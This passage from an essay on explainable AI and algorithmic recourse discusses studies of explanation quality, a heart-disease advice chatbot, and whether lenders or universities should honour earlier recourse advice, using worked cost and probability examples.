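Asking people to rate explanations is easier. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) presents a questionnaire for rating how well people could act on an explanation. Its ratings agreed with the judgements of a separate group of participants, who compared explanations in pairs. This suggests that researchers can use the questionnaire to identify the explanations that people consider better. Giving people more control doesn't always help them understand. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive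 and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) cites a study of GAM Coach, a tool that lets users try out changes themselves. Users liked the control, but counterintuitive plans sometimes confused them.

*Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) describes a chatbot that explains predictions of heart disease and recommends ways to lower the risk. A language model turns counterfactual explanations into advice and checks whether it is practical. The design also includes fixed rules against absurd recommendations, such as telling an overweight young patient to exercise less. In a study with 34 participants, people who had used chatbots before made better use of the explanations than novices did. If the two groups were equal in size, each had 17 people, too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than one standard deviation. The research questions covered how participants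 used the advice, how well they understood and trusted it, and how demanding they found the task, but not whether anyone's health improved or whether robust advice serves people better than ordinary advice.

To tell whether robust advice helps people, we also need to know how many of them complete it. Suppose half of all applicants complete the nearest advice, and 60% of those are still successful after the bank retrains its model. Then 30% of applicants get a loan and 20% make the effort in vain. Suppose robust advice works for 95% of those who complete it, but only 30% of applicants do so because it asks for more. Then 28.5% get a loan and 1.5% make the effort in vain, so robust advice leads to slightly fewer loans but far less wasted effort. If 40% completed it, robust advice would be better on both counts. Retraining experiments can estimate how often completed advice still works, but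 only a study of real applicants can measure completion rates.

### Should institutions honour their earlier advice?

Robust methods require applicants to make larger changes up front to guard against model changes that the lender controls. The lender decides when to retrain, knows how much its models tend to vary, and can spread the cost of a mistake over many loans, while an applicant has one income and can't see the next model. This is a strong argument for a contractual promise by the lender to honour its advice, as Wachter and colleagues suggested.

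The promise may also cost the lender little. Suppose the lender earns £1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses £5,000 on one that isn't, so it breaks even at a default risk of about 17%. If the new model estimates a 20% risk for applicants who followed the old advice to earn £55,000, honouring that advice costs the lender an average of £200 per loan. The alternative is to ask every such applicant in advance to earn another £3,500 a year. If the new model differs from the old one only because of a new random start, neither is clearly more accurate, and the promise may cost nothing on average.

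A lender's promise to honour its advice becomes expensive if the advice encouraged gaming. With a default risk of 50%, each honoured promise costs the lender £2,000, and it may also harm the borrower by leaving her with a debt she can't repay. König and colleagues call such a guarantee "a binding commitment to misclassification". They argue that advice should either stay valid indefinitely or have a clear expiry date, and that institutions should recommend real improvements, which any accurate model will detect. A lender that recommends real improvements would seldom need its promise, but the promise would still protect applicants if the lender's causal assumptions were wrong.

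A fixed number of places sets a harder limit. Suppose a university with 10 places promises one to each of 40 refused applicants if they meet certain conditions, and expects a quarter of them to do so. If they act independently, there is a 42% chance that more than 10 will qualify. With 25 promises, the chance falls to 3%, but in a typical year more than half of the places would still go to people with promises, and new applicants would have to compete for the rest. Fonseca and colleagues suggest telling people the probability that the advice will work by a given date. This is more honest than giving advice without mentioning that it might fail, but applicants still bear all the risk.

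A promise also doesn't help someone who can't carry out the advice, and it works only where the institution controls the outcome. A lender can keep its promise by approving the loan, but a clinic that gives a patient insulin advice from GlyTwin can't guarantee the result, because the advice succeeds only if the patient's blood sugar returns to normal.
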